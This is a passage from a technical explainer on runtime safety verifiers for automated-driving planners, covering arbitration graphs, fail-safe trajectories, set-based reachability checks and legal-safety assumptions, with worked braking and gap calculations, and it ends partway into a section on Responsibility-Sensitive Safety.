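# Runtime verifiers for behaviour components in automated driving: what must be shown before a planner may select a manoeuvre

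## How a planner selects a behaviour and where the verifier sits

In automated driving, a runtime verifier is software that checks a planned movement against an explicit safety condition before the vehicle carries it out. It runs several times a second while the vehicle drives and checks only the movement about to begin. Traditional verification happens before release, when engineers try to show that a program behaves correctly in every case it can meet. Nobody can list all those cases for a program that drives in city traffic, so part of the verification happens at runtime.

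The verifier sits in the planner. A navigation module picks the route, and a controller turns a target movement into steering and acceleration within milliseconds. Between the two, the planner chooses manoeuvres that last roughly 5 to 20 seconds, such as a lane change or a stop at a junction. It sends the controller a trajectory, which is a series of timed positions and orientations.

Some developers train a single model for the whole chain from sensor data to trajectory. Others build the planner from behaviour components, software modules that each handle one manoeuvre. Each component can use whatever method suits its manoeuvre, such as an optimiser for lane following or a learned model for merging into dense traffic. But different teams write the components to different standards, and a single bad one can steer the vehicle into another car. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and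 Lauer, 2024; revised March 2026) describes a planner that checks each component's output before acting on it, with one exception. Orzechowski had already worked out most of the detail in his German doctoral thesis, *Verhaltensentscheidung für automatisierte Fahrzeuge mittels Arbitrationsgraphen*, defended in 2022. Orzechowski is Spieker's former name, so the two texts belong to one line of work and do not independently confirm each other.

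### Components, conditions and arbitrators

A behaviour component has three functions that the rest of the planner can call. The invocation condition is true if the manoeuvre can start in the present situation. The commitment condition is true as long as a manoeuvre already under way can continue. The command function computes what the vehicle should do, which in driving is a trajectory. All three take as input the environment model, the vehicle's computed picture of the road, itself and other road users. A component maps a situation *s* to a command *u*, and it is applicable in *s* if either of its conditions is true.

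A small urban planner needs five components. The conditions below follow Orzechowski in shortened form; the ego vehicle is the automated vehicle itself.

| Component | Can start if | Can continue while |
|---|---|---|
| Follow lane | the ego vehicle is in a lane of its route | the same holds |
| Change lane left, change lane right | a neighbouring lane exists on that side, the law permits the change, and traffic in that lane is far enough away in metres and in seconds | the change is incomplete and traffic in the target lane stays far enough away |
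| Park | the ego vehicle is almost at a standstill beside a parking space, and the area it needs is visible and free | that area stays visible and free, and the vehicle has not yet reached its parking position |
| Emergency stop | always | always |

For some manoeuvres, the conditions for starting and continuing differ on purpose. At a junction, Orzechowski uses one threshold for starting and another, closer to the junction, for continuing. With a single threshold, an approaching car near the limit could make the planner start, stop and start again.

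An arbitrator ranks the applicable components and selects one, using no traffic-specific logic. A priority arbitrator follows a fixed order, a cost arbitrator ranks the option with the lowest expected cost first, and other versions run options in sequence or pick at random. Because an arbitrator offers the same three functions as a component, engineers can nest arbitrators to form a hierarchy called an arbitration graph. In the urban example, a cost arbitrator compares following the lane with changing to either side, for instance by how well each lane serves the route. A priority arbitrator at the root of the graph selects among this cost arbitrator, parking and the emergency stop. The scheme comes from robot football, where the components were skills such as dribbling and shooting.

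### The arbitration algorithm

In robot football the arbitrator filtered the applicable options, chose one and returned its command for execution. Spieker and colleagues add a check before the choice becomes final. In each planning cycle the arbitrator at the root goes through these steps:

1. It keeps only the options that are applicable in the present situation.
2. It sorts them by its own strategy, such as priority or cost.
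3. It requests a command from the option at the top of the list.
4. It passes this command to the verifier and, if the command passes, returns it for execution.
5. If the command fails, it moves to the next option and repeats the request and the check.
6. If the list runs out, it returns an error value, NO_SAFE_OPTION.

The verifier can only accept or reject trajectories; it does not repair them or rank the safe ones. The vehicle therefore drives the highest-ranked trajectory that passes, which need not be the safest. For example, if the cost function favours the other lane, the planner selects a lane change that passes the check by a centimetre over lane-following with plenty of room.

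An option on the root's list may itself be an arbitrator. The lower arbitrator first runs the same procedure on its own options, then returns either a command that has passed verification or the error value. If it returns the error value, the root tries its next option. Different levels can use different verifiers. Spieker and colleagues suggest reserving computationally heavy verifiers for the higher levels because fewer candidates reach them.

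This loop is simplified. Orzechowski wants at least five decisions a second, which leaves 200 milliseconds for each. In his example, a component gets 180 milliseconds, and the remaining 20 are for checking and choosing. Computing commands for a long list of options one at a time would exceed that limit, so his design computes them in parallel for only the best few candidates, such as the top three. The arbitrator also cuts off any component that exceeds its time and treats the missing command as an error. If the top three candidates all fail, a good option ranked fourth is not considered in that cycle, and the vehicle may drop to a more cautious behaviour than the situation required.

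### Why a component's own precondition is no guarantee

A verifier is still useful for a lane change, even though the invocation condition already includes a minimum distance to other cars. The planner evaluates that condition before the component has computed a trajectory, so the condition covers only the situation. Even if the gap is large enough, a bug in the optimiser may produce a path that clips the car behind. Other conditions, such as the one for crossing a junction, rely on a forecast of what other drivers will probably do. An engineer has also picked the thresholds by judgement.

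Orzechowski openly treats these conditions as heuristics. For pulling out of a parking space in a 30 km/h zone, he computes how much of the lane must be visible. If an approaching car brakes at 1 m/s², which he considers a fair demand on its driver, it needs *v*²/2*a*, or 34.4 m, to stop. A reaction time of 1 s brings the distance to 42.7 m. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the total is about 17 m. Both figures are valid, but the shorter one relies on the other driver braking hard.

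Orzechowski decides against writing the full safety check into the invocation condition, partly because the condition would then have to compute the whole trajectory, which is the computationally demanding part of the work. Each component would also have its own version of the check, whereas a verifier in the arbitrator applies the same test to all components, whoever wrote them. The conditions still affect how well the vehicle drives, because over-optimistic ones repeatedly produce proposals that the verifier must reject, so Orzechowski recommends generous margins in them. In simulation, Spieker and colleagues deliberately loosened a lane-change condition, and the vehicle crashed when no verifier was used.

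### How the design differs from a behaviour tree

Finite state machines are an older design related to these modular planners. Each driving mode is a state, with explicit transitions between states. The number of possible transitions can grow with the square of the number of states. Stanford's team in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition for driverless cars, left two states out of its diagram because almost every other state led to them.

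Behaviour trees are the closer competitor. They come from computer games, and roboticists have used them increasingly since 2012. The inner nodes of a tree determine which node the program evaluates next. The leaves are condition nodes, which test something, and action nodes, which do something. The program runs through the tree at a fixed rate, and each node returns a status: running, completed or failed.

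The comparison in Spieker and colleagues centres on that status. An action node reports how its action is going, and in some designs it has direct access to the actuators, so there is no common point where another module could inspect the movement beforehand. A behaviour component returns a trajectory for a later module to execute, so the arbitrator can check the trajectory before it is executed.

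In a tree, preconditions are separate nodes, so the engineer who assembles it has to put "left lane free" before "change lane left". If the engineer omits or misplaces the node, the action can run without the test. A behaviour component includes its own preconditions, wherever it is placed in the graph.

The comparison comes from the designers of arbitration graphs, who credit behaviour trees with modularity, reuse and a selection process that people can follow during operation. Part of the claimed advantage is convention, since an engineer could route the output of every action node in a behaviour tree through a common check and gain much of the same protection. The arbitration graph still has a uniform command that a verifier can read by default, whereas a tree needs extra design work to provide one. The graph's designer must still place an option that is always applicable at the root and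 put the fallbacks in the right order.

### What a component has to deliver

In Orzechowski's design, each component returns two trajectories because the safety check requires both. The planned trajectory carries out the intended manoeuvre, and the fail-safe trajectory brings the vehicle to a safe state if it has to abandon the plan. The command also contains outputs such as the indicator signal and any radio messages to other vehicles or the infrastructure.

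The new plan and the fail-safe trajectory share their first stretch. Suppose a planning cycle starts at *t*₀ and ends at *t*₁. The vehicle follows the previous plan until *t*₁, so the new plan has to match the old one until then; otherwise steering and acceleration would jump. The next cycle ends at *t*₂, which is the earliest the vehicle could leave the new plan for the fail-safe trajectory, so the two have to be identical up to *t*₂. With cycles of 200 milliseconds, the shared stretch lasts 0.4 s, which is 6 m at 15 m/s.

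If the fail-safe trajectory passes the safety check, the check has also covered the part of the planned trajectory that the vehicle can drive before its next decision. The rest of the plan may run through space that another car could reach. Orzechowski treats freedom from collision with the predicted movements of others as desirable for the planned trajectory, but not required. The planner can therefore head for a gap that is safe only if the other driver behaves normally, provided a way out still exists if the driver does not.

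The thesis makes traffic rules a soft requirement because a vehicle sometimes has to break one, for example to make room for an ambulance. In the 2024 paper, Spieker and colleagues instead have a verifier check that the planned trajectory follows traffic rules. A strict check would reject the manoeuvre that makes room for the ambulance unless its designers wrote in an exception.

### The three checks

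Orzechowski divides the verifier into three tests, and a command has to pass all of them.

- Valid format. The trajectory uses the correct coordinate frame, contains at least two poses (positions with orientations), has at least one of them in the future, spaces them evenly in time and expresses the orientations in properly normalised numbers.
- Physically drivable. A simple model of the vehicle's motion shows that the trajectory stays within limits on speed, acceleration, jerk, steering angle, rate of turn and sideways acceleration.
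- Safe in traffic. For every time interval up to the planning horizon, the space that the ego vehicle would cover on its fail-safe trajectory does not overlap the worst-case occupancy of any other road user, meaning all the space which that road user could reach by then under stated limits on its behaviour.

Each test returns zero for a pass and an error code otherwise. Spieker and colleagues use two verifiers in the later paper. One checks validity, which includes the vehicle's limits and the traffic rules, and the other checks safety.

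The format test catches ordinary programming errors, such as a badly normalised orientation, before they reach the controller, and it assumes almost nothing about the world. The drivability test assumes something about the road surface, because a limit on braking or sideways acceleration that fits dry asphalt is too high on ice. The traffic test assumes the most. Its claim to prove a fail-safe trajectory safe holds only while other road users stay within the stated limits.

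### The fallback layers

If a command is rejected, the arbitrator tries its other options before treating the situation as an emergency. Designers can add options for this purpose. One way is to run a second copy of the same component, which may find a usable trajectory where the original failed if the optimisation starts from a random point. Another is to cover the same manoeuvre with a different method, such as a conservative planner as a stand-by for a learned one, which also helps when the first method has a systematic flaw. In Orzechowski's design, the arbitrator monitors a regular signal from each component, restarts any component that crashes and removes it from the available options if it crashes too often.

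When none of the ordinary manoeuvres is available, three fallback layers follow in order:

1. Continue the last manoeuvre. Each trajectory covers several seconds, so the previous one can bridge a short failure as long as it is still drivable and not too old.
2. Run the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle. The verifier has already accepted it, and the acceptance stands if no assumption has broken since then.
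3. Make an emergency stop, which brings the vehicle to a standstill.

The emergency stop is the last resort and the only command that does not have to pass the verifier. Spieker and colleagues exempt it from the check, while the thesis allows it to run even after a failed check, which has the same effect. The algorithm's main loop executes other commands only if they have passed, so if the verifier could also block the emergency stop, the vehicle could be left moving with no new command. By the time the planner reaches the emergency stop, the assumptions behind the fail-safe trajectory may also have failed, and a verdict based on those assumptions would then be of little use. Instead of the check, Spieker and colleagues require the emergency stop to be simple, deterministic and reliable, and to work without contextual knowledge.

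A stop without contextual knowledge takes no account of the lorry behind. Orzechowski concedes that a vehicle halting in front of roadworks may endanger traffic more than one with a specialised manoeuvre for getting past them. So it matters how often a vehicle ends up in the last layer, and a verifier that rejects too much will send it there more often. He also gives two accounts of what happens when an assumption breaks, say because a pedestrian steps into the road unexpectedly, and an implementation has to choose between them. In one, the planner abandons the fail-safe trajectory and brakes to an emergency stop. In the other, it still drives the old fail-safe trajectory, as the best available way to reduce the risk.

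### One lane change under two assumptions

A calculation with round numbers shows the role of assumptions. The ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and proposes to move into the left lane at constant speed, 20 m ahead of a car doing 25 m/s (90 km/h). A simple safety condition is that the car behind must be able to slow to 15 m/s before it reaches the ego vehicle.

The follower closes at 10 m/s. During its driver's reaction time *t* the gap shrinks by 10*t* metres, and while the car brakes at a rate *b* it shrinks by a further 10²/2*b*. The gap it needs is therefore

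*d* = 10*t* + 100/(2*b*).

Assuming the other driver reacts after 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s², the required gap is 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 m. This exceeds the 20 m available, so the verifier rejects the lane change. If the assumed braking is 6 m/s² instead, the required gap falls to 10 + 8.3 = 18.3 m and the verifier accepts. Only the assumed braking differs between the two cases, and the decision changes from rejection to acceptance at 5 m/s².

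If the verifier assumes that the following driver will brake at 6 m/s² and the driver brakes at only 4 m/s², the follower hits the ego vehicle at a closing speed of about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h), even though the software worked as specified. The same problem can arise when the verifier assumes 4 m/s², because assuming a reaction time of 0.7 s instead of 1 s reduces the required gap to 19.5 m, and the verifier then approves the manoeuvre.

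The result depends on sensor data in the same way. If the environment model puts the follower at 25 m/s when it is really doing 26 m/s, the distance actually required under the 6 m/s² assumption is 21.1 m, but the verifier computes 18.3 m and accepts. The overlap test in Orzechowski's design compares areas over time rather than a single distance, but it also takes its starting values from the environment model and uses assumed limits on the speed and acceleration of other road users.

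### Where the responsibility goes

In a conventional project, each developer is responsible for one component, and a system engineer is responsible for how the components fit together. Spieker and colleagues argue that this works for a few simple components but breaks down as their number grows. Their design moves responsibility for safety to the verifiers. The developer of an experimental lane-change component no longer has to show that it is always right, because the vehicle can use it only when its output passes verification.

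This helps because a one-page safety condition is easier to examine than a dozen planners. But components still have to supply the fail-safe trajectory, and a component that seldom finds an acceptable one leaves the vehicle in its fallback layers. A more serious limitation is that the components and the verifier use the same environment model. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the model contains no reachable occupancy for the cyclist, so the invocation condition is true and the overlap test passes. Such designs therefore protect much less against bad perception than against bad planning, and Orzechowski leaves faults in sensors and computing hardware outside the scope of his thesis.

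The arbitration algorithm works with any verifier, and he writes that others could or even should replace his, because the occupancy method makes far-reaching assumptions. One assumption is that vehicles keep within their lanes, but a real bus may overhang its lane. Spieker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own design, that the safety of the whole vehicle now depends mainly on its verifiers' assumptions.

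## Proofs under worst-case assumptions about other traffic

Orzechowski's overlap test belongs to a method called set-based verification, which computes sets of possible movements instead of individual forecasts. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, presented an early version and tried it on a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Their safety guarantee covers only the uncertainties and behaviours in their model, and the later work has the same limitation.

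Ordinary forecasts cannot guarantee that a manoeuvre will avoid a collision, because a planner can simulate only some of the infinitely many ways another driver might behave. Probability distributions cannot guarantee it either. Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (2016) that a computed collision probability of zero does not mean that a collision is impossible. Their method instead determines what other traffic participants could do under stated limits, without assigning probabilities.

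### Where another car could be

Althoff and Magdici put five limits on every other vehicle:

- It stops accelerating at a set top speed, which engineers can place above the legal limit.
- Beyond a certain speed, engine power limits its acceleration, which then falls in inverse proportion to speed.
- It does not drive backwards in a lane.
- Its total acceleration, in whatever direction, never exceeds a maximum *a*.
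- It stays on the road and changes lanes only where markings and traffic rules allow.

The limits on engine power and total acceleration come from physics. The others come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many national traffic codes are based.

The reachable set contains every state (position, speed and heading) that the vehicle can have at time *t*:

*R*(*t*) = { *x*(*t*) : *x*(0) ∈ *X*₀ and *u*(*τ*) ∈ *U* for all *τ* ≤ *t* }.

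*X*₀ is the set of states the vehicle may be in now, given measurement error, and *U* is the set of steering and acceleration inputs that the limits permit. The worst-case occupancy *O*(*t*) is the area that the vehicle's body covers in at least one reachable state.

Nobody can compute these sets exactly, so Althoff and Magdici compute larger ones from two simplified models. Each model ignores some of the limits, so its set contains every movement that obeys all of them, and perhaps others. The intersection of the two sets therefore contains every movement that obeys all the limits.

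One model keeps the limit on total acceleration and the ban on reversing. Leaving reversing aside, a car at position *s*₀ with velocity *v*₀ must be inside a circle at time *t*, with

centre *s*₀ + *v*₀*t* and radius ½*at*².

With *a* = 8 m/s², the radius is 1 m after half a second, 4 m after one second, and 36 m after three. The car's dimensions must be added to this radius.

The other model works out how far the car can get along its lane under the speed and power limits. A driver who cuts corners gets further than one who keeps to the middle, so the model measures progress along the inside edge of each bend and jumps to the opposite edge where the bend reverses. Sideways, it lets the car be anywhere in the lane. The final occupancy is the overlap of both results with the road surface:

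*O*(*t*) = *O*₁(*t*) ∩ *O*₂(*t*) ∩ *O*road.

At a fork, the software repeats the calculation for every lane that the car could take.

Checking only single instants could miss a collision between them, because a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m in half a second, more than twice its length. The software therefore merges the occupancies over a whole time interval, initially half a second long. Merging overstates the area occupied at any one instant, so if an overlap appears, the software halves the interval and checks each half again.

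In 2016, predicting one vehicle over 3 s took just under 0.2 s. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020), predicting all road users over 2 s took about 10 ms on average on a test car's computer. This average fits within the 20 ms that Orzechowski sets aside for checking and choosing, but some cycles took much longer. The computing load also varies with the number of road users. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gruber and Althoff) handles this by first producing a coarse, cautious verdict and then refining it while computing time remains.

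### When a trajectory passes

The ego vehicle does not follow its planned trajectory perfectly. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, give two ways to allow for this. The software can enlarge all other road users by a safety margin, or it can compute a reachable set for the ego vehicle too.

Let occ(*x*) be the area that the ego vehicle covers in state *x*, and let *O*(*t*) now stand for the occupancies of all other road users together. The collision-free states at time *t* are

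*F*(*t*) = { *x* : occ(*x*) ∩ *O*(*t*) = ∅ }.

It is not enough for a trajectory to stay in *F* until it ends. It could finish a metre from a wall at 50 km/h and still count as collision-free. Pek and Althoff therefore define a smaller set of states, which they call invariably safe:

*S*(*t*) = { *x* ∈ *F*(*t*) : some way of driving on from *x* stays in *F*(*t*′) for every later *t*′ }.

A fail-safe trajectory from *t*₀ to *T* passes if *x*(*t*) ∈ *F*(*t*) for the whole time and *x*(*T*) ∈ *S*(*T*).

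### What the end state must satisfy

Computing all of *S* would take too long for a moving vehicle, so the software uses a smaller set that is guaranteed to lie inside it. If the occupancy is too large or the safe set is too small, the software errs towards rejecting safe trajectories.

Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, begin with standstill. A vehicle stopped behind another stopped vehicle stays safe by not moving, provided it is allowed to stand there and no other road user can reach it. They then work backwards in small time steps. An earlier state is also safe if the vehicle can get from it to that standstill without entering any other road user's occupancy.

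A moving vehicle can also be in an indefinitely safe state if it keeps enough distance to the vehicle ahead. When the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle, the distance is

*d* = *vδ* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*),

where *v*, *b* and *δ* are the ego vehicle's speed, braking and reaction delay, and *w* and *c* are the speed and braking of the car ahead. Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a delay of 0.4 s and an ego vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s². If the car ahead also manages 8 m/s², then 10 m is enough. If it manages 10 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 17.8 m. Both values appear in this literature: Althoff and Magdici used 10 m/s², from the friction of good tyres on a dry road, while Koschi and Althoff set 8 m/s² as their default. So "worst case" means the worst case within parameters that an engineer has chosen.

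A state can also be safe because the vehicle can swerve. Moving 3.5 m sideways with a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s² takes 0.94 s, or 1.34 s with the same delay. At 25 m/s, the vehicle needs 33.4 m to swerve round a stationary obstacle and 49.1 m to stop short of it. At 8 m/s, stopping takes less distance than swerving, 7.2 m compared with 10.7 m. Swerving is safe only if the neighbouring lane also offers a safe distance.

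Neither calculation rules out a collision with the car behind the ego vehicle in its own lane. Pek and Althoff ignore following vehicles unless the ego vehicle changes lanes, because the law requires a following vehicle to keep a safe distance. A fail-safe trajectory can therefore pass the check even if it brakes hard in front of a tailgating lorry.

### Induction over a whole drive

A check of the next few seconds does not by itself cover the rest of the journey. Pek and Althoff extend it by induction, a form of proof in which each step relies on the one before.

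In the base case, the vehicle is standing still in a safe place. If the first proposal passes, the vehicle drives it. If not, its fail-safe trajectory is to stay where it is.

For the inductive step, suppose that in cycle *k* the vehicle is driving a verified trajectory, made up of the safe first part of its plan followed by a fail-safe trajectory. In cycle *k* + 1 the planner proposes a new plan. If the new plan and its fail-safe trajectory pass verification, the vehicle switches to them. Otherwise, it stays on its current trajectory, whose fail-safe part leads to a state in *S*.

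In both cases the vehicle is on a verified trajectory in cycle *k* + 1, so the same argument applies to cycle *k* + 2 and to every cycle after it. The argument holds however often the planner fails or misses a deadline, since a late result is treated as no result. Once the situation clears, a new proposal can pass verification and the vehicle resumes normal driving, even partway through a fail-safe manoeuvre.

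The designs differ on where the fail-safe trajectory should branch off from the plan. Orzechowski branches at the earliest moment when the next decision can take effect. Althoff and Magdici estimate how long the check will take and branch just after that. Pek and Althoff branch at the last moment when a collision-free escape still exists, so that the safety system intervenes as late as possible. A late branch gives the planner more cycles to find a better option, but makes the fail-safe manoeuvre more abrupt if it finds none.

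### The premise that breaks the induction

The inductive step relies on the old fail-safe trajectory still being safe when the vehicle needs it. This holds as long as every road user has stayed inside the occupancy predicted when the trajectory passed verification. A driver who brakes harder than the limit or enters a lane that the rules closed to him may be in space that the old proof treated as free. If no new trajectory passes in that cycle either, the vehicle has no verified trajectory left to drive, and in the design of Spieker and colleagues it then makes an unverified emergency stop.

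CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool by Koschi and Althoff, drops an assumption about an individual road user as soon as it detects a violation. Once someone has entered a forbidden lane, the tool allows that he may enter others, so his predicted occupancy grows. If he exceeds a numerical limit, the tool raises that limit to the measured value plus a margin, for example 0.5 m/s² for acceleration. Althoff and Magdici call their approach inherently safe because dropping an assumption makes the ego vehicle more cautious. This is true for the next trajectory the planner proposes, but the vehicle accepted its current trajectory under the old assumption, and the larger occupancy may now block its way out.

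*Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* starts from this case. The paper marks a point of no return and a point of guaranteed arrival along a planned trajectory, for instance during an overtaking manoeuvre. The vehicle keeps its long-term guarantee in the safe sections, but a violation in a critical passageway can leave it exposed. The planner therefore tries to make these passageways as short as possible before setting off, which reduces the risk but does not restore the inductive safety argument.

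The proofs also assume that the ego vehicle brakes and steers as well as its model predicts, and that its environment model contains every road user within view. Pek and Althoff also set software errors aside and assume redundant hardware in their work on safe states.

### A stopping calculation

A vehicle drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a bend and can see 25 m of clear road. Anything could be standing just beyond, so the verifier treats the limit of view as a wall. As before, the planned and fail-safe trajectories share their first 0.4 s, so the vehicle covers 6 m at constant speed before it can brake. The distance to standstill is

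*d* = 0.4*v* + *v*²/(2*b*).

On a dry road with *b* = 8 m/s², this gives 6 + 14.1 = 20.1 m, which is within the 25 m, so the proposal passes. On a wet road with *b* = 5 m/s², it gives 6 + 22.5 = 28.5 m, and the proposal fails. To pass on the wet road, the vehicle would have to slow to 13.9 m/s, about 50 km/h.

Suppose the road is wet but the verifier assumes it is dry. The proposal passes because the verifier calculates that the vehicle will stop with 5 m to spare. If a broken-down car stands at the 25 m mark, the vehicle hits it at 5.9 m/s (21 km/h). The collision happens because the braking value assumed for the ego vehicle was too high, even though every step of the proof was correct and no other road user broke a rule.

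Pek and Althoff require that, at every moment until it stops, the braking vehicle stays behind the nearest point that any road user ahead could occupy at that moment. Checking only the final distance is not enough because the free space changes as traffic moves.

### Road users that the sensors cannot see

Being able to stop within the visible distance prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle round a bend, but not with a car that comes out of a hidden side road. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* treats unseen space as if it held road users whose position and speed are known only as ranges. The 2018 paper reports that, at three simulated junctions with blocked views, the vehicle had no collisions and still got through at a reasonable speed.

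Koschi and Althoff turned this into a general procedure with phantom road users. Their software determines the border of the field of view and finds every stretch of it that crosses a lane, a cycle path or a pavement. It fills each stretch that matters to the ego vehicle's route with one phantom. A phantom car may have any speed from zero to the permitted maximum, and a phantom pedestrian may also face in any direction. The software then predicts the phantoms' movements as it does those of other road users. At a simulated junction in Munich, with a sensor range of 33 m and several blocked views, it created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

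A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s approaches a van parked 15 m ahead. A pedestrian could be standing behind the van, 1.5 m from the vehicle's path. Koschi and Althoff's default top speed for pedestrians is 2 m/s, so a pedestrian there could reach the path in 0.75 s. The vehicle cannot stop within 15 m or pass the van within 0.75 s. If the specification allows people to cross there, the verifier rejects the plan, and the vehicle has to slow down until it can see round the van. The prediction does not cover a child who runs out at 4 m/s and reaches the path in less than 0.4 s.

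The method adds phantoms only outside the field of view, which Koschi and Althoff define as the area in which the sensors are *guaranteed* to detect everyone. A cyclist whom the sensors miss inside that field therefore gets no phantom. Because the method covers only space that the software marks as unobserved, the boundary of the field must be accurate. If the software draws the field too large, it removes phantoms that would have covered cyclists the sensors miss.

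### Legal safety

If the verifier allowed for everything that other road users could physically do, the vehicle could hardly drive beside them. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* sets out the weaker goal that Althoff's group pursues, called legal safety, which requires that the automated vehicle never cause an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Koschi and Althoff argue that absolute safety cannot be achieved anyway, because anyone can drive into the back of the automated vehicle. They add that there would be no collisions if every road user met the standard of legal safety.

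Their specification has eleven constraints. The main ones, with the default values, are these:

| Assumption about others | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest acceleration or braking | 8 m/s² for motor vehicles, 3.5 for cyclists, 1 for pedestrians | physics |
| Greatest speed | 70 m/s, 12 m/s and 2 m/s for the same groups | physics and a machinery-safety standard |
| Speeding | up to 1.2 times the posted limit | traffic law |
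| Lanes | no changing into lanes for oncoming traffic | traffic law |
| Priority | no entering an area where someone else has right of way | traffic law |
| Distance to the ego vehicle | no following too closely and no cutting in right in front | traffic law |

Users can adjust the values or switch off individual rules, and the table is more lenient than the law in places. For example, it allows for drivers doing 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. But several entries rule out things that people do every day, such as cutting in or running faster than 2 m/s. On Koschi and Althoff's test drives, the software had to relax some of the limits, most often because of measurement error or an incomplete map, but sometimes because a road user had broken one.

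Pek and Althoff anticipate the objection that nobody can restrict what others do. They reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and that most probabilistic methods give none. They add that after a collision the operator can show that somebody else broke a rule. This is valuable in court, and it also lets an authority inspect the specification, but it is less useful to the person in the other car. A driver who cuts in 5 m ahead has broken the rule on distance, and the proof does not show whether the ego vehicle could have avoided him. Data from real traffic are needed to determine how often people leave the permitted set, because no such proof can establish this.

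### Do the sets grow until the car cannot move?

A practical objection is that worst-case occupancies soon cover the road. The radius grows with the square of time, so doubling the horizon quadruples it. Two cars side by side with 1.5 m between them could touch after 0.6 s if either accelerated sideways towards the other at 8 m/s². If the verifier assumed only physical limits, it would reject every plan to drive past another car. Pek and Althoff acknowledge that the verifier may reject so many plans that the vehicle has no safe trajectory left.

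Removing unlawful movements shrinks the predicted sets most. The ban on cutting in directly ahead reopens the lane beside a passing car, and the ban on entering oncoming lanes does the same on a two-way road. A simple method computes everything a car could reach and then cuts out the forbidden area, but this keeps places the car could reach only by driving through that area. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) instead removes the rule-breaking movements themselves, in an example with a no-overtaking sign, which gives a smaller area that still contains every lawful movement. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff shrink the sets further by accounting for how vehicles restrict one another; for example, a car cannot drive through a stationary one.

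This first remedy gives the vehicle more room by adding assumptions, which weakens the guarantee. The other two do not weaken it. One is to verify only a short part of the plan. Althoff and Magdici plan several seconds ahead using the likely behaviour of other traffic, but prove only the first part of that plan together with its fail-safe ending. The other is to replan. After 0.2 s the sensors have measured every car again, and the new sets start from those measurements instead of growing from the old sets. A gap that was predicted to be closed three seconds ahead may therefore be open when the vehicle reaches it.

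The horizon must be long enough for the fail-safe trajectory to reach its end state. From 15 m/s, with the 0.4 s delay and braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle needs 2.3 s to stop, and by then the circle around another car has a radius of 21 m. On a wet road, stopping takes 3.4 s. A trajectory that ends at a safe following distance can be shorter, which is why Pek and Althoff allowed end states other than standstill.

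*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) explicitly uses the same division, with an efficient planner that works with probabilities and a fail-safe trajectory, planned against worst-case occupancies, as backup. The objection therefore rules out planning a whole manoeuvre against the worst case, but not checking its next few seconds. The check still reduces comfort and progress, to a degree that depends on the traffic. On Koschi and Althoff's test drives, the planner failed to find a safe trajectory in only a few situations, and in one of them the map data lacked the information that the ego vehicle had right of way.

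### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply the check to planners it was not designed for. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions and reachability analysis to test them. The system uses likely trajectories to capture how road users react to one another, and worst-case sets for safety. In parallel, it computes fail-safe solutions that end in an invariably safe state. As in the work of Pek and Althoff, the guarantee covers all behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules and models. It does not depend on the quality of the language model, so a poor model reduces the vehicle's progress without invalidating the proof.

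*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes fail-safe switching as reactive, because the vehicle changes to a prepared response once it has observed or reliably inferred an event. A proactive planner instead keeps several branches open, say one for a car that cuts in and one for a car that does not, and commits to one only when it knows which is happening. According to the review, researchers mostly handle internal faults reactively and increasingly use branches for uncertain encounters with other road users. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues favour combining the two, with a reactive filter checking a proactive plan. Branches give the vehicle more room to manoeuvre because each has to work against only one possibility, whereas a single fail-safe trajectory has to work against all lawful behaviour at once.

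Other researchers try to make the sets smaller by learning them from data. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds on reachable sets learned while driving. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a model to predict occupancy sets and scores it on how much of the actual future movement the sets cover and how much area they take up. Larger sets tend to cover more movement but take up more area. The induction needs the sets to contain the true movement every time, which high coverage does not guarantee. If a learned set missed the true movement in one prediction out of a thousand, a vehicle making five predictions a second about a single neighbour would have a miss every 200 seconds on average. Most misses would be harmless because the neighbour would not be heading for the fail-safe trajectory, but the claim about the whole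 drive would then rest on a measured frequency rather than a proof.

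## Proofs under assumptions of reasonable driving

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, relies mainly on formulas for the distance that two road users must keep, rather than predicting occupancies. It adds rules for what each must do once the distance is too short.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive the model from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts settle case by case what is reasonable. RSS puts numbers on five rules that most drivers would recognise:

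- Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where the view is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The numbers have to match human judgement and still allow normal driving. A rule that a lane change must never make another driver adjust speed would be cautious, but it would block traffic.

### The safe following distance

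Two cars drive in the same lane, and the leader brakes suddenly. The follower has speed *v* and response time *δ*, during which it accelerates at *a* in the worst case. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The leader has speed *w* and brakes at a rate of at most *c*.

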